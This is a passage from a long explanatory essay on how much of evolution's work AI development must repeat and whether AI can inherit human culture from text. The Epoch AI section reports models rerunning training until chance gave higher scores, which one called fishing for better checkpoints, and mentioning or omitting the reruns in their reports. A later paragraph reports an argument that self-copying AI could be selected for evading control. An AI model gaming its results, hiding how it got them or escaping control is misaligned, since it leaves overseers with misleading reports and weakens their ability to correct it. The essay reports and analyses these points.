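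The most worrying possibilities are that our ancestors happened to start with a rare kind of nervous system that could evolve into a human brain, or that a very unlikely change occurred after our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. Octopuses are some evidence against the first, because they independently evolved a complex brain from a very simple one. Engineers can also abandon an unpromising design.

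The second possibility is harder to dismiss. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on an online forum, proposes that human intelligence combines an easy part, which selection could improve gradually, with a hard part that appeared by luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. If so, engineers might have to copy the hard part from the brain because they could never find it themselves. The evolutionary timeline is consistent with one such step, and no other species has evolved human-level intelligence. But nobody has identified a hard part in the brain, and the post's argument that one exists relies on loose analogies with problems that are hard to compute.

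Language would be an obvious candidate for a lucky accident. But language models become fluent without built-in rules of grammar, which makes it less likely that using language requires an extremely rare mechanism. Language may still have been hard to invent, but AI developers don't need to repeat the invention because they can train their models on human text.

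## How much of evolution's work AI research has to repeat

Even if AI developers can skip the origin of life and the invention of language, they still need some process that does what evolution did to produce a brain that can learn. People who compare AI with evolution disagree about which part of AI development corresponds to that process, and so about how much of the work is already done.

### Byrnes's two analogies

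Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), criticises a comparison that he thinks people in AI safety often make. Natural selection is an outer process that produced the brain, so gradient descent, another outer process, might produce human-level AI in the same way. Byrnes breaks this "evolution analogy" into three ingredients:

- People write an outer algorithm, which searches automatically for an inner one.
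- The outer algorithm does most of the design. It finds out what the inner algorithm should be and how it should work, and the programmers can't explain the result.
- The inner algorithm is the whole AI. It can answer a hard question without further help from the outer one, just as a person can answer without waiting for the next generation to evolve.

Byrnes expects human-level AI to have only two of these three ingredients. If programmers use automated search only to choose a few settings, such as the number of layers in a network, they are still the designers. If the outer algorithm has to keep running while the AI thinks, the system is more like a brain that never stops learning than the product of a finished search.

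In the analogy Byrnes prefers, the genome corresponds to the source code, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's way of thinking corresponds to the trained model. The AI side of the analogy has no evolutionary process, because programmers write the code instead.

Byrnes's main argument is that an automated search has to run its candidates many times, so they should run quickly, and that searching is only worth the trouble if people couldn't write the algorithm themselves. A program that labels photographs is a good candidate because a computer can run it thousands of times a second, and it has to contain a huge amount of detail about what trucks and dogs look like. But a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and it relies on a few general principles that people could write down, such as that things seen before will probably turn up again. Byrnes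 concludes that people should write the learning algorithm and let it learn the details.

A slow search also yields little information. Suppose each candidate needs three months to learn enough about the world for a fair test. Programmers could then run 40 rounds of tests in ten years. If they test 1,000 candidates in each round and keep the best, they gain about ten bits of information per round (2¹⁰ is 1,024), or 400 bits in all. That might be enough to tune a few dozen settings, but not to design an unfamiliar learning algorithm from scratch.

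Byrnes adds that a design found by blind search would probably run slowly, because neural networks mostly multiply matrices. If the design needs a memory or a sorted list, the search has to build one out of matrix multiplications. A programmer would have used the computer's own memory, which is much faster. Today's AI agents avoid part of this problem by writing ordinary code and running it.

The historical part of the argument has weakened since 2021. Byrnes pointed out that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that attempts to automate this work had not matched the best human designs. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a computer had discovered a new reinforcement learning rule that beat all existing rules on a standard set of Atari games. People still designed the networks and the search, but the computer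 did much more than tune a few settings.

Byrnes thinks the weakest point in his argument is that a model might finish training with a great deal of knowledge and then keep adding to it without changing its parameters. He gives two reasons for doubting that this will happen. First, a model that already knows what is in a biology textbook gains little in training from learning how to read one. Second, developers would have to solve the same problem twice, once in the training algorithm and again inside the model, where they would not understand the solution.

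Current models have moved some way towards this case. They can learn an unfamiliar notation from a page of instructions, and agents keep notes during long tasks. However, a model loses what it learned once the text is no longer in its input, unless somebody saves the notes or trains it again. It is unclear whether this is enough for human-level AI, or whether AI needs to learn continuously, more like a brain.

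### Whether pretraining does evolution's job

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, thinks pretraining plays the role that Byrnes gives to programmers. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built most of that skill into its brain. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, but developers can train a network to imitate documents from the internet, which gives it enough built-in knowledge and ability for reinforcement learning to work.

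Karpathy's experience supports this. At OpenAI he worked on agents that were supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. They pressed keys more or less at random, and they succeeded so rarely that they had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, and the agents work much better. Pretraining therefore supplies something that reinforcement learning badly needs, though this doesn't show that evolution supplied the same thing to animals.

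Patel objected that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both. A model absorbs facts and also develops procedures for using the text in front of it, including ways to learn from examples there. He mentioned research in which small networks, trained to continue a list of points on a line, learned to work out the line from the points they were given. Their parameters seemed to carry out something like gradient descent. If this is right, an automated search found a learning procedure that nobody had written. This is a problem for Byrnes's division of labour, though a procedure for fitting lines is far simpler than one that could master a profession.

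Karpathy thinks the facts models learn may hold them back, because models rely on them too much and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of this knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. No one has yet shown how cleanly the knowledge can be separated from the methods.

Karpathy doesn't think pretraining reproduces an animal mind. In *The space of minds* (2025), he describes animal intelligence as the product of a very particular kind of optimisation, and as one point in a large space of possible minds. Animals had to survive in a dangerous physical world, which language models never had to do.

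| View | What does evolution's job | What corresponds to learning in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The evolution analogy, which Byrnes rejects | Gradient descent | Whatever the finished model works out as it runs |
| Byrnes | Programmers, by writing a learning algorithm | Training |
| Karpathy | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning and other later training |

Rich Sutton, the author of "The Bitter Lesson", thinks language models are the wrong place to start. In Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argues that people are animals first and that language is a thin layer on top. He says that if we understood a squirrel, we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. A squirrel learns by doing things and seeing what happens, and nobody shows it the right answers. A language model learns what a person would say, which Sutton distinguishes from learning what will happen. He also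 argues that it has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens can show it that it was wrong.

Patel asked why developers couldn't begin with a language model and then add learning from experience. He pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn those of an action in the physical world. He saw nothing wrong in principle with starting from human knowledge, but said that researchers who had done so in the past became attached to it, and more scalable methods outperformed theirs.

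Since that interview, the same combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning has produced agents that complete long software tasks. These tasks also have checkable answers, so Sutton's reply still applies, but the agents' success makes it harder to call the starting point a dead end. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning.

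If Karpathy is right, developers already have a rough substitute for much of what evolution did. Byrnes and Sutton both thought the most important part, a learning algorithm good enough for human-level AI, was still missing. One way to compare these views is to ask how much evolution could have put into a newborn brain.

### How much the genome can hold

As Kurzweil argued against Allen and Greaves, the human genome is far too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. It has 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four letters and so holds two bits, for a total of about 775 megabytes. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes would be right if each letter took up a whole byte.) The adult brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. Recording only whether each is strong or weak would take one bit per connection, or about 16,000 times as much as the genome holds. Recording which of the brain's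 roughly 100 billion neurons each connection leads to would take another 37 bits per connection, bringing the total to about 600,000 times as much as the genome holds.

Byrnes infers from this gap that people learn nearly all of their knowledge after birth. But he later added a correction, because the number of connections doesn't measure information. A brain with 100 trillion connections in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. And 775 megabytes can hold the text of about a thousand books, so the genome's size alone doesn't rule out a lot of inborn knowledge.

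Much less than the whole human genome is available to specify the brain. Comparisons between mammals suggest that selection preserves only about a tenth of the genome, or less than 80 megabytes, and that tenth has to build the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. Baum estimates the genome's useful content at 10 megabytes, and Kurzweil estimates 25 megabytes for the brain.

A language model has no such bottleneck. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 180 times as much as the genome. Developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so Patel calculates that its parameters hold only about 0.07 bits for each token it read. That is a tiny fraction of the information in the text, but it is still far more than a person can inherit through DNA. Patel's objection to Karpathy is therefore strong. Evolution couldn't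 have passed on knowledge the way pretraining does, because the genome is too small to hold it.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that natural selection strongly favours simple solutions that work in many situations, because it has to shape a whole brain through a small number of genes. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, so it can store an enormous number of specific patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this is why the language models of 2024 seemed shallower than people, though they found the shallowness harder to see in 2025.

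They also mention an advantage that selection has over gradient descent. A mutation can change how the brain is built, while gradient descent only sets the parameters of a network whose layout people have already chosen. Those people are doing a part of evolution's job that gradient descent doesn't.

### How fast selection can learn

The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could store in it. In his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, the physicist David MacKay worked out a limit on how quickly selection could add that information.

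MacKay imagines a genome of G bits. Each bit has one right value, and an organism's fitness is the number of bits it has right. Each generation produces twice as many young as can survive, and the fitter half live. How fast the average fitness rises depends on how much the young differ from one another.

Without sex, each child is a copy of its parent with a few mutations. The children's scores differ by only about one bit, so keeping the better half can raise the average by at most about one bit per generation.

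With sex, each child takes each bit at random from one of its two parents. Its score therefore varies like the number of heads in a long series of coin tosses, with a typical spread that grows as √G, where G is the number of bits in the genome. Keeping the better half of the children raises the average score by an amount that also grows as √G. For a genome of 100 million bits, a little more than Baum's estimate for human DNA, √G is 10,000, and MacKay's formula gives a gain of about 3,000 bits per generation when half the bits are right.

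The lower limit also follows from counting survivors. Suppose two parents have 16 children and two survive. Selection has picked one child in eight, which is three bits of information, since 2³ is 8. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* uses this calculation, which goes back to work by the geneticist Motoo Kimura. If the parents have four children and two survive, the limit is one bit.

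If selection added one bit of information per generation, the 240,000 or so generations since our split from the chimpanzees could have added 30 kilobytes, about as much as the text of a long magazine article. That total includes everything selection changed in our line, including the hips, hands and skin as well as the brain.

This is the low case, because apes and people reproduce sexually. In MacKay's model with sex, a genome of 100 million bits goes from half right to completely right in about 25,000 generations. Our ancestors had nearly ten times as many generations, so the speed of selection would hardly have limited them.

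The true figure is probably somewhere between the two. MacKay's higher figure assumes that each bit improves fitness by the same amount regardless of the others. Real genes often work only in combination, and sex breaks up good combinations as well as creating them. Parents also pass on DNA in long blocks, not letter by letter. Yudkowsky's lower figure is also doubtful. He added a note that a simple simulation of a sexually reproducing population had failed to match his result. A second version of the simulation, by the computer engineer Wei Dai, suggested that selection could maintain much more genetic information, perhaps enough for the whole human genome to be meaningful.

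The genomes provide a rough check. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million single letters, and about half of those changes happened in the human line. Even if all of them had been useful, which they weren't, the new letters would amount to only about four megabytes of information. Longer inserted, deleted or copied stretches would add to this, but many of those also have no known effect.

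The genetic difference between an ape's mind and ours probably amounts to little information, perhaps well under a few megabytes. This fits Hsu's view that the step from monkey to human was comparatively easy, and Henrich's view that culture accounts for much of the remaining difference. But the small size is only weak evidence that engineers could find the difference easily. A 30-kilobyte file has 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible forms. The genetic changes also worked only because they were made to an ape's brain, which had taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

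### Zador and the rules for wiring a brain

Like Kurzweil, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador concludes that the genome must contain rules for making connections, such as an instruction for one type of cell to connect to nearby cells of another type. One rule can govern billions of connections. Zador, quoted in Nautilus, compares the genome to CliffsNotes, study guides that reduce a novel to its main plot and themes.

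Zador thinks AI lacks these rules, so it has to learn from scratch what a newborn animal gets from its genes. Most animals learn rather little. A bee can visit flowers and a fly can dodge a swatter without learning how. People learn much more, but he thinks they can because evolution prepared their brains for it, particularly for language.

Zador's laboratory has tested the idea on simple tasks. Nikhil Bhattasali, a student there, gave a simulated worm a network of about two dozen neurons, based on the wiring of the real worm *C. elegans*. The simulated worm learned to swim much sooner than it did without that wiring. In 2024, Zador and colleagues published a method in which a small network, acting as a genome, generates the connections of a larger one. Even when the small network held hundreds of times less information than the large one, the large one could recognise handwritten digits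 fairly well before any training of its own. These experiments show that compact rules can encode useful abilities, but not that AI needs the particular rules that evolution found.

If those rules are the hard part of intelligence, the small size of the genome doesn't make the engineers' task much easier. Evolution tested its rules on vast numbers of animals for more than 500 million years, and most of that work might have gone into a few megabytes that nobody knows how to write. Engineers would have to either work out the rules from real brains, which would support the view that AI needs neuroscience, or search for them, which could push the computation required back towards the evolution anchor. Larger training runs might improve performance without ever making up for the missing rules.

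The history of language models is evidence against this, at least for language. Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program for training small language models, is about 600 lines of code, or roughly 30 kilobytes. By coincidence, this matches the low estimate for how much information selection added in our lineage. The figure somewhat understates what the program needs, since it also depends on large software libraries and a modern chip, much as a genome depends on a living cell. Even so, a short set of human-written rules is enough to produce fluent text when the network has enough data and computation.

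Zador can reply that a child learns language from far fewer words than a language model does, and that language is the ability for which human data is most plentiful. His examples in Nautilus are loading a dishwasher and tidying a room. No comparable amount of data exists for such tasks, so a lack of inherited rules should limit AI most there.

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill University, suggests in the same article that researchers should optimise an AI system and use the result as the starting point for the next generation, as evolution does, rather than build in specific behaviours. Researchers have tried several versions of this evolutionary approach.

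### What artificial evolution has produced

In 2020, Esteban Real, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google published AutoML-Zero, an attempt to evolve machine learning algorithms from almost nothing. Each candidate was a short program that began with three empty parts, one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. Random mutations added, removed or changed instructions, and the search copied better programs more often. The researchers supplied the three-part structure, 65 mathematical operations and the test, telling two kinds of small image apart.

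The search first found straight-line fits, then two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent. It also found some refinements that people had already invented, such as averaging a network's parameters during training. The best evolved program was right 84.1 percent of the time on one set of tasks, compared with 82.2 percent for a simple two-layer network that people had designed. So evolution rediscovered the basic method of modern AI without being given it, but it worked in a language made of exactly the operations that such a method needs, and it got no further than small networks.

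In 2023, Xiangning Chen, Chen Liang and colleagues at Google used a similar method to find a new algorithm rather than rediscover a known one. They evolved the part of a training program that decides how to change each parameter, starting from AdamW, the standard choice at the time. The result was Lion, a simpler rule that uses less memory and did better on several tasks. People had to tidy up the evolved program before they could see what it did. The search improved only one component of a system that people had designed.

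Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) replaced random mutations with changes suggested by a language model. It keeps a collection of programs, gives some of the better ones to the model, and prompts it to change them. A second program then runs and scores each new version. This deals with Yampolskiy's objection that small random changes tend to break code, because a language model can suggest changes a programmer might try.

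People gave AlphaEvolve a problem, a starting program and an automatic way to score answers. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of that general kind, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7 percent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, and a faster version of one operation that cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Gemini generated AlphaEvolve's mutations and had been trained on much of the code people have published, so the search started with far more help than natural selection had.

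Later systems have used the same method. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues (2025), is an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps many past versions to build on. After 80 rounds, its score on a test of repairing real software had risen from 20 to 50 percent. The agent gained better tools and ways of working, such as comparing several attempted solutions, but the language model inside it never changed. ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, mainly reduced the number of candidates the search had to try. It found a record-setting way to pack 26 circles into a square after about 150 candidates, where earlier systems had needed thousands.

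Joseph Bejjani, Aaron Walsman and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute took nearly the opposite approach and gave their search no goal (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*). They simulated worlds laid out as grids, one of which had about a million squares and 10,000 agents, each with a small neural network for a brain. An agent that gathered enough food and water could reproduce, and its offspring's network had random mutations. The agents received no reward signal and didn't learn during their lives.

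The researchers supplied the world, its resources, the agents' senses, and the rules for eating, fighting and reproducing, so only the agents' behaviour evolved. When food and water were far apart, agents with something like a compass evolved to travel from the sea to the land and back. Better senses also affected whether the agents evolved to attack one another. In small worlds, useful behaviour sometimes appeared and then died out after a run of bad luck, while larger populations kept it more reliably.

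The agents in Walsman's simulated world do evolve without a target, but they are still very far from intelligent. Cotra's estimate of life on Earth includes about 10¹⁷ worms for every agent in that world. Walsman says the aim is to find out what certain behaviours need in order to evolve, not to engineer better AI soon. He doesn't know whether evolving something as clever as an octopus would take a whole planet or only a small, well-designed world. Ahuja and Schmidt couldn't determine this either when they looked for the world that could produce intelligence with the least computation.

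In these experiments, the searches that people helped most produced the most useful discoveries, while the one with the least help produced agents that can find water. We should expect this pattern if engineers need shortcuts to come close to evolution's results.

Some biologists think AI will soon evolve in a fuller sense. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry discuss "evolvable AI" in a *PNAS* article of April 2026. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they expect AI agents to meet all the conditions for Darwinian evolution before long: the agents would copy themselves, with inherited differences that affect how well they spread. Such evolution could be much faster than biological evolution, because an AI system could pass on what it had learned, which DNA can't do, and could improve its offspring by design instead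 of waiting for a lucky mutation. MacKay's limits wouldn't apply, because they assume that all changes are random.

The three are mainly worried about control. Animal breeders mostly chose traits such as milk or wool, which didn't make the animals better at escaping. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might make it better at escaping. Any imperfect attempt to stop AI systems from copying themselves would also favour the systems that evaded it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They point out that evading control doesn't require human-level intelligence, since the rabies virus has no intelligence and still manipulates the behaviour of mammals. Their argument is about what could happen if people stopped choosing which systems to copy. It doesn't show that such evolution would reach human-level AI sooner than ordinary research.

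### Who does evolution's part today

If people do evolution's job by inventing better ways to learn, has AI begun to take over from them? Epoch AI tested this directly (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen this invention, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent their own training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

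Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 percent, and Sol seemed to have achieved that by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

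Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. This is a serious weakness in anything meant to do what evolution did, because a search that rewards lucky scores will keep useless changes.

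Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on descriptions of the human method. They still didn't match its results, although Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the original paper. So the models had trouble both coming up with the idea and making it work once they had it.

The test covers one invention, and a human team might also have failed to produce something as good on demand. Epoch chose the paper on the original method because the method had worked, and nobody counts the many research projects that led nowhere. A fairer comparison would give the same task and the same computing time to human researchers who hadn't seen the paper.

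Other evidence suggests a similar division between improving a known method and inventing a new one. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) found that Fable 5 was the best of three models at the well-defined task of changing a small image-recognition network so that it trains faster. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested models on automated research without internet access and found that they differed greatly in how well they chose and carried out experiments. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions combined techniques similar to published ones.

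AI companies describe a larger role for their models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (2026), Sol carried out the later stages of another model's training with only loose instructions. Anthropic says people now make less than a tenth of the decisions about direction in its research, though it limits this claim to incremental work between major changes of approach. This is compatible with Epoch's result, because a company could hand nearly all its routine decisions to models and still depend on people for the few decisions that matter most.

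People still invent most of the important learning methods, as Byrnes predicted, and the models that help them mostly recombine ideas from human writing. That could change quickly. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities AI research depends on are improving fast, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse on their test.

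## Whether AI can take over human culture by learning from text

The models that help with AI research today mostly recombine ideas from human writing. But if people owe most of their abilities to knowledge that earlier generations built up, a machine that learns from human writing could acquire a large part of human intelligence without repeating the history that produced it. Sceptics reply that a culture includes more than its texts, and that a system trained on texts has only the results of human thinking.

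### What a model can inherit

Steven Byrnes has remarked that AI developers don't face the start-up problem early humans had, when there was little worth learning from other people. Their models can learn from an existing culture, much of it in a form that computers can read.

AI researcher Quintin Pope's explanation of human progress makes this inheritance look very valuable. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that human ability jumped when culture began to save some of what each generation learned, without a sudden improvement in the brain. In other animals, nearly all of what a generation learns is lost when that generation dies.

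Pope estimates that culture moves roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution, even if only one ten-thousandth of what a brain learns gets into the culture. A brain that makes two small updates a second would make about 1.3 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. The estimate assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which nobody has measured. On MacKay's account, selection might add anything from one bit to thousands of bits per generation. But culture would still be about 100 times faster if Pope's estimate were a thousand times too high.

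Pope argues against people who expect AI to make a similar sudden jump. Evolution involved about a billion times more steps of learning within lifetimes than of genetic change, and nearly all of that learning was lost. Developers put most of their computation into training one large model, so they have no comparable loss to eliminate. Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly if it speeds up AI research or gathers its own training data.

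Present-day models share one weakness with the animals Pope describes, because an agent usually loses what it worked out during a task. Recovering that knowledge would probably help, but the amount lost is far less than a billion times what goes into training.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) explain in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* why text might pass on more than facts. Every vocabulary contains thousands of distinctions that somebody once had to discover. Very few people could invent number words, but children learn them easily. People without these words struggle with exact quantities, even when they live in a society that uses numbers all the time.

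Lupyan and colleagues argue that to predict text, a learner must work out what produced it. For example, knowing that glass breaks helps it continue the sentence "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it". A powerful enough learner therefore ends up with what they call "a compressed model of the world" as people see and describe it.

Lupyan and colleagues draw part of their evidence from people with little or no language. Deaf children who are never exposed to a conventional sign language struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding what others think. Adults who lose language after a stroke often do worse on nonverbal reasoning tasks. But Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues found that the brain's language areas stay inactive while people work with numbers or think about other minds, and concluded that language serves communication, not thought. Lupyan and colleagues reply that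 a skill can shape the rest of the mind during development even if it ends up in its own part of the brain.

The most direct test would compare AI models trained on language with similar models trained only on other data. Lupyan and colleagues predict that models without language would do poorly at analogies and at reasoning about other minds, but they haven't run the test.

### A technology or an agent

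Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, agree that these models owe their success to human culture, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They think it is a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, sums up what many buyers and sellers know, and a shopper can use it without understanding how the product is made. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

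On this view, a model learns the contents of a culture but not the abilities that create them. People act on a changing world, revise their beliefs when the evidence changes, and set themselves new goals. Proponents of this view write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." They accept that an artificial system could one day have these abilities, but they don't think making current models larger will produce them. They also expect models to be least accurate in situations that were rare or absent in the training data.

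This describes pretraining well, but it fits today's agents less well. An agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries something else is acting on a small world and revising its beliefs about it. Farrell and colleagues published their article in March 2025, when the best models could manage software tasks of about an hour. A cultural technology can also solve new problems, so calling these systems cultural technologies doesn't settle what they will be able to do.

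James Evans, one of the four, still holds this view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) treat AI as a cultural and social technology, but they also call a model "a new actor" that is rewriting the culture it was built to measure. They review research that predicted from the published record which discoveries separate teams would make at nearly the same time. If many discoveries are that close to what people have already written, a system trained on most of that writing may be well placed to make them.

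A related objection is that intelligence requires taking part in a culture. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, gives an example from law. A model trained on court judgments has never decided a dispute or written an opinion that later judges cited, limited or overturned. It has learned from the products of cultural transmission without taking part in the process, and Bakshi suggests that perhaps no single system can reach general intelligence that way.

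Bakshi concedes that it is harder to show that taking part in a culture is necessary than to show that its products are. A mathematician who read everything but never published might still be brilliant, despite contributing nothing to the culture. The objection is stronger as a claim about civilisations, which would stop advancing if nobody passed anything on.

### What people never wrote down

Text can pass on only what somebody understood well enough to describe and thought worth describing. Hadza bow makers couldn't fully explain their bows, and many skills take years of practice beside people who already have them. Henrich told Patel that men in hunting societies run fastest and see best in their early twenties, but the best hunters are between 36 and 40. At 18, men in these societies don't yet bring home enough food to feed themselves. The older men know the animals and their tracks,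 and very little of that knowledge is on the internet.

Contact between people also matters in fields that write nearly everything down. According to Henrich, men are nine times more likely to patent in a particular field if their father did, as are women if their mother did. The fields can be as narrow as natural and synthetic adhesives, so genes are an unlikely explanation. People who grew up in Silicon Valley tend to patent in computing even after they move to New York. Companies cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops.

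Patents are public, so something besides the documents must be influencing these inventors. Henrich thinks the main factor is their choice of what to work on. If so, the text may contain the knowledge an inventor needs but show little about which problems are worth the effort.

The lack of a written record limits AI more in some kinds of work than in others. Programmers write down most of what they do, and an agent can practise on a computer for very little money. But a model that has read every nursing textbook may still miss much of what an experienced nurse notices on entering a room. Developers can collect videos and data from robots, but they would have to do so deliberately, whereas the text already existed.

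### Henrich's mixed view

Patel asked Henrich in 2025 whether AI would be superhuman at cultural learning. He imagined billions of future AI systems that learn every academic field and copy everything they know to one another. If larger and better-connected populations innovate more, such a population ought to innovate far more than humans do.

Henrich agreed that AI could greatly expand the collective brain, but wondered whether it would lack some sources of human innovation. Many innovations began as mistakes, when somebody copied a technique wrongly and got something better. Others came from chance meetings. Wars, pandemics, bad weather and economic crises also force societies to change, and Henrich worried that a uniform population of AI systems would have too few such shocks. He also mentioned that developers might run out of training data.

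Henrich's other reservation was about institutions. He argues that the medieval Church's marriage rules broke up large European kin groups into small families, with far-reaching effects on how those societies worked. He isn't sure an AI would have thought of that. No person designed the result either, and he believes it emerged over centuries because of its effects.

Patel suggested that developers could run many AI communities with different cultures and copy whichever did best. Henrich liked the idea but warned that an exact copy of a successful organisation may fail ten years later because everything around it has changed. Keeping many variants would help with that. Henrich said he had no strong opinions on the subject, and for now he pictured AI as a tool for groups of people, who have things they care about and want to invent.

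Software can easily produce errors, since language models already generate words partly at random, but identifying the rare useful ones is much harder. Human cultures did this slowly, as households that prepared their cassava badly fell ill, and an AI system needs some other test.

### Go, where the rules supply the test

The game of Go is the best evidence that AI can do without human culture. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol after training on human games and then playing against itself. AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and played more or less at random. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search used this output to look ahead and find better moves. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games. Within days AlphaZero was stronger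 than any human player, although people had been developing the game for thousands of years.

AlphaZero could learn Go by playing against itself because the rules define exactly which moves are legal and who has won. It could play millions of games entirely on a computer, and every result it learned from was correct. To learn medicine this way, a program would need a simulated patient that responds to every treatment as a real patient would, which nobody has.

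People have since learned from these programs. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that human Go players improved considerably after AlphaGo, and they test whether a machine's discovery can last in a human group. Players made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy, which people tend to avoid, was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links. Each group had five generations of eight players, and each new generation could watch and copy players from the one before. In half of the 30 groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines.

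Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the best strategy. The machines found it in under five minutes, partly because they could practise on 1,000 networks in the time people had to practise on six. People in all 15 mixed groups learned it from the machines, and in nine of these groups every later generation used it, long after the machines were no longer in the groups. Between 30 and 50 percent of those players could also describe it in words.

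Brinkmann and colleagues designed the puzzle so that people would miss the answer but could easily learn it. People often can't learn so easily from what a machine finds. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but hasn't given biologists a new intuition they can use. Still, the experiment shows that a machine can contribute to a culture as well as draw on it, which weakens Bakshi's contrast between the products of culture and the process.

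### Whether language models build on one another

If language models have inherited the ability to accumulate knowledge, groups of them should improve over generations. In an early experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in 2024, agents repeatedly chose how much to give one another. The top half survived each round and advised the newcomers. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that cooperation grew over ten generations when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't grow reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

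*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which language-model agents have to find food, live for at most 100 steps and can leave written notes for later agents. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for sharing energy, then to a formal protocol and a detailed plan. In another, agents posted orders to report to a "command hub", and others answered with manifestos for freedom. It is hard to tell how much of this apparent accumulation of culture the agents developed themselves rather than reproduced from training, because the models' training data included text about protocols and manifestos, and another language model decided which notes descended from which.

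Mathematics allows a stricter test, because answers are right or wrong. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, had four small models solve problems and check one another's solutions. A solution went into a shared memory only if every other model accepted it, and the models then trained on it. Their average scores on four benchmarks rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points, which was 2.9 to 6.5 points more than the best method that trained each model alone.

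The checking mattered most. With it, the four models' average score rose from about 41 percent to 55 percent. When Zhuang removed it, the average fell to 38 percent, so passing on unchecked work was worse than having no culture at all. Even with checking, the models improved only on problems that larger models could already solve.

The most informative experiment tests whether models can pass on something they have discovered. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small worlds with hidden rules and invented names, so that an agent couldn't rely on its training data. In one world, an agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover that some lamps show the correct dial settings and that pressing a button starts a countdown. An agent's "life" ends when it succeeds, runs out of moves or breaks a fatal rule. The starting position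 changes every time, so memorizing a sequence of moves doesn't help.

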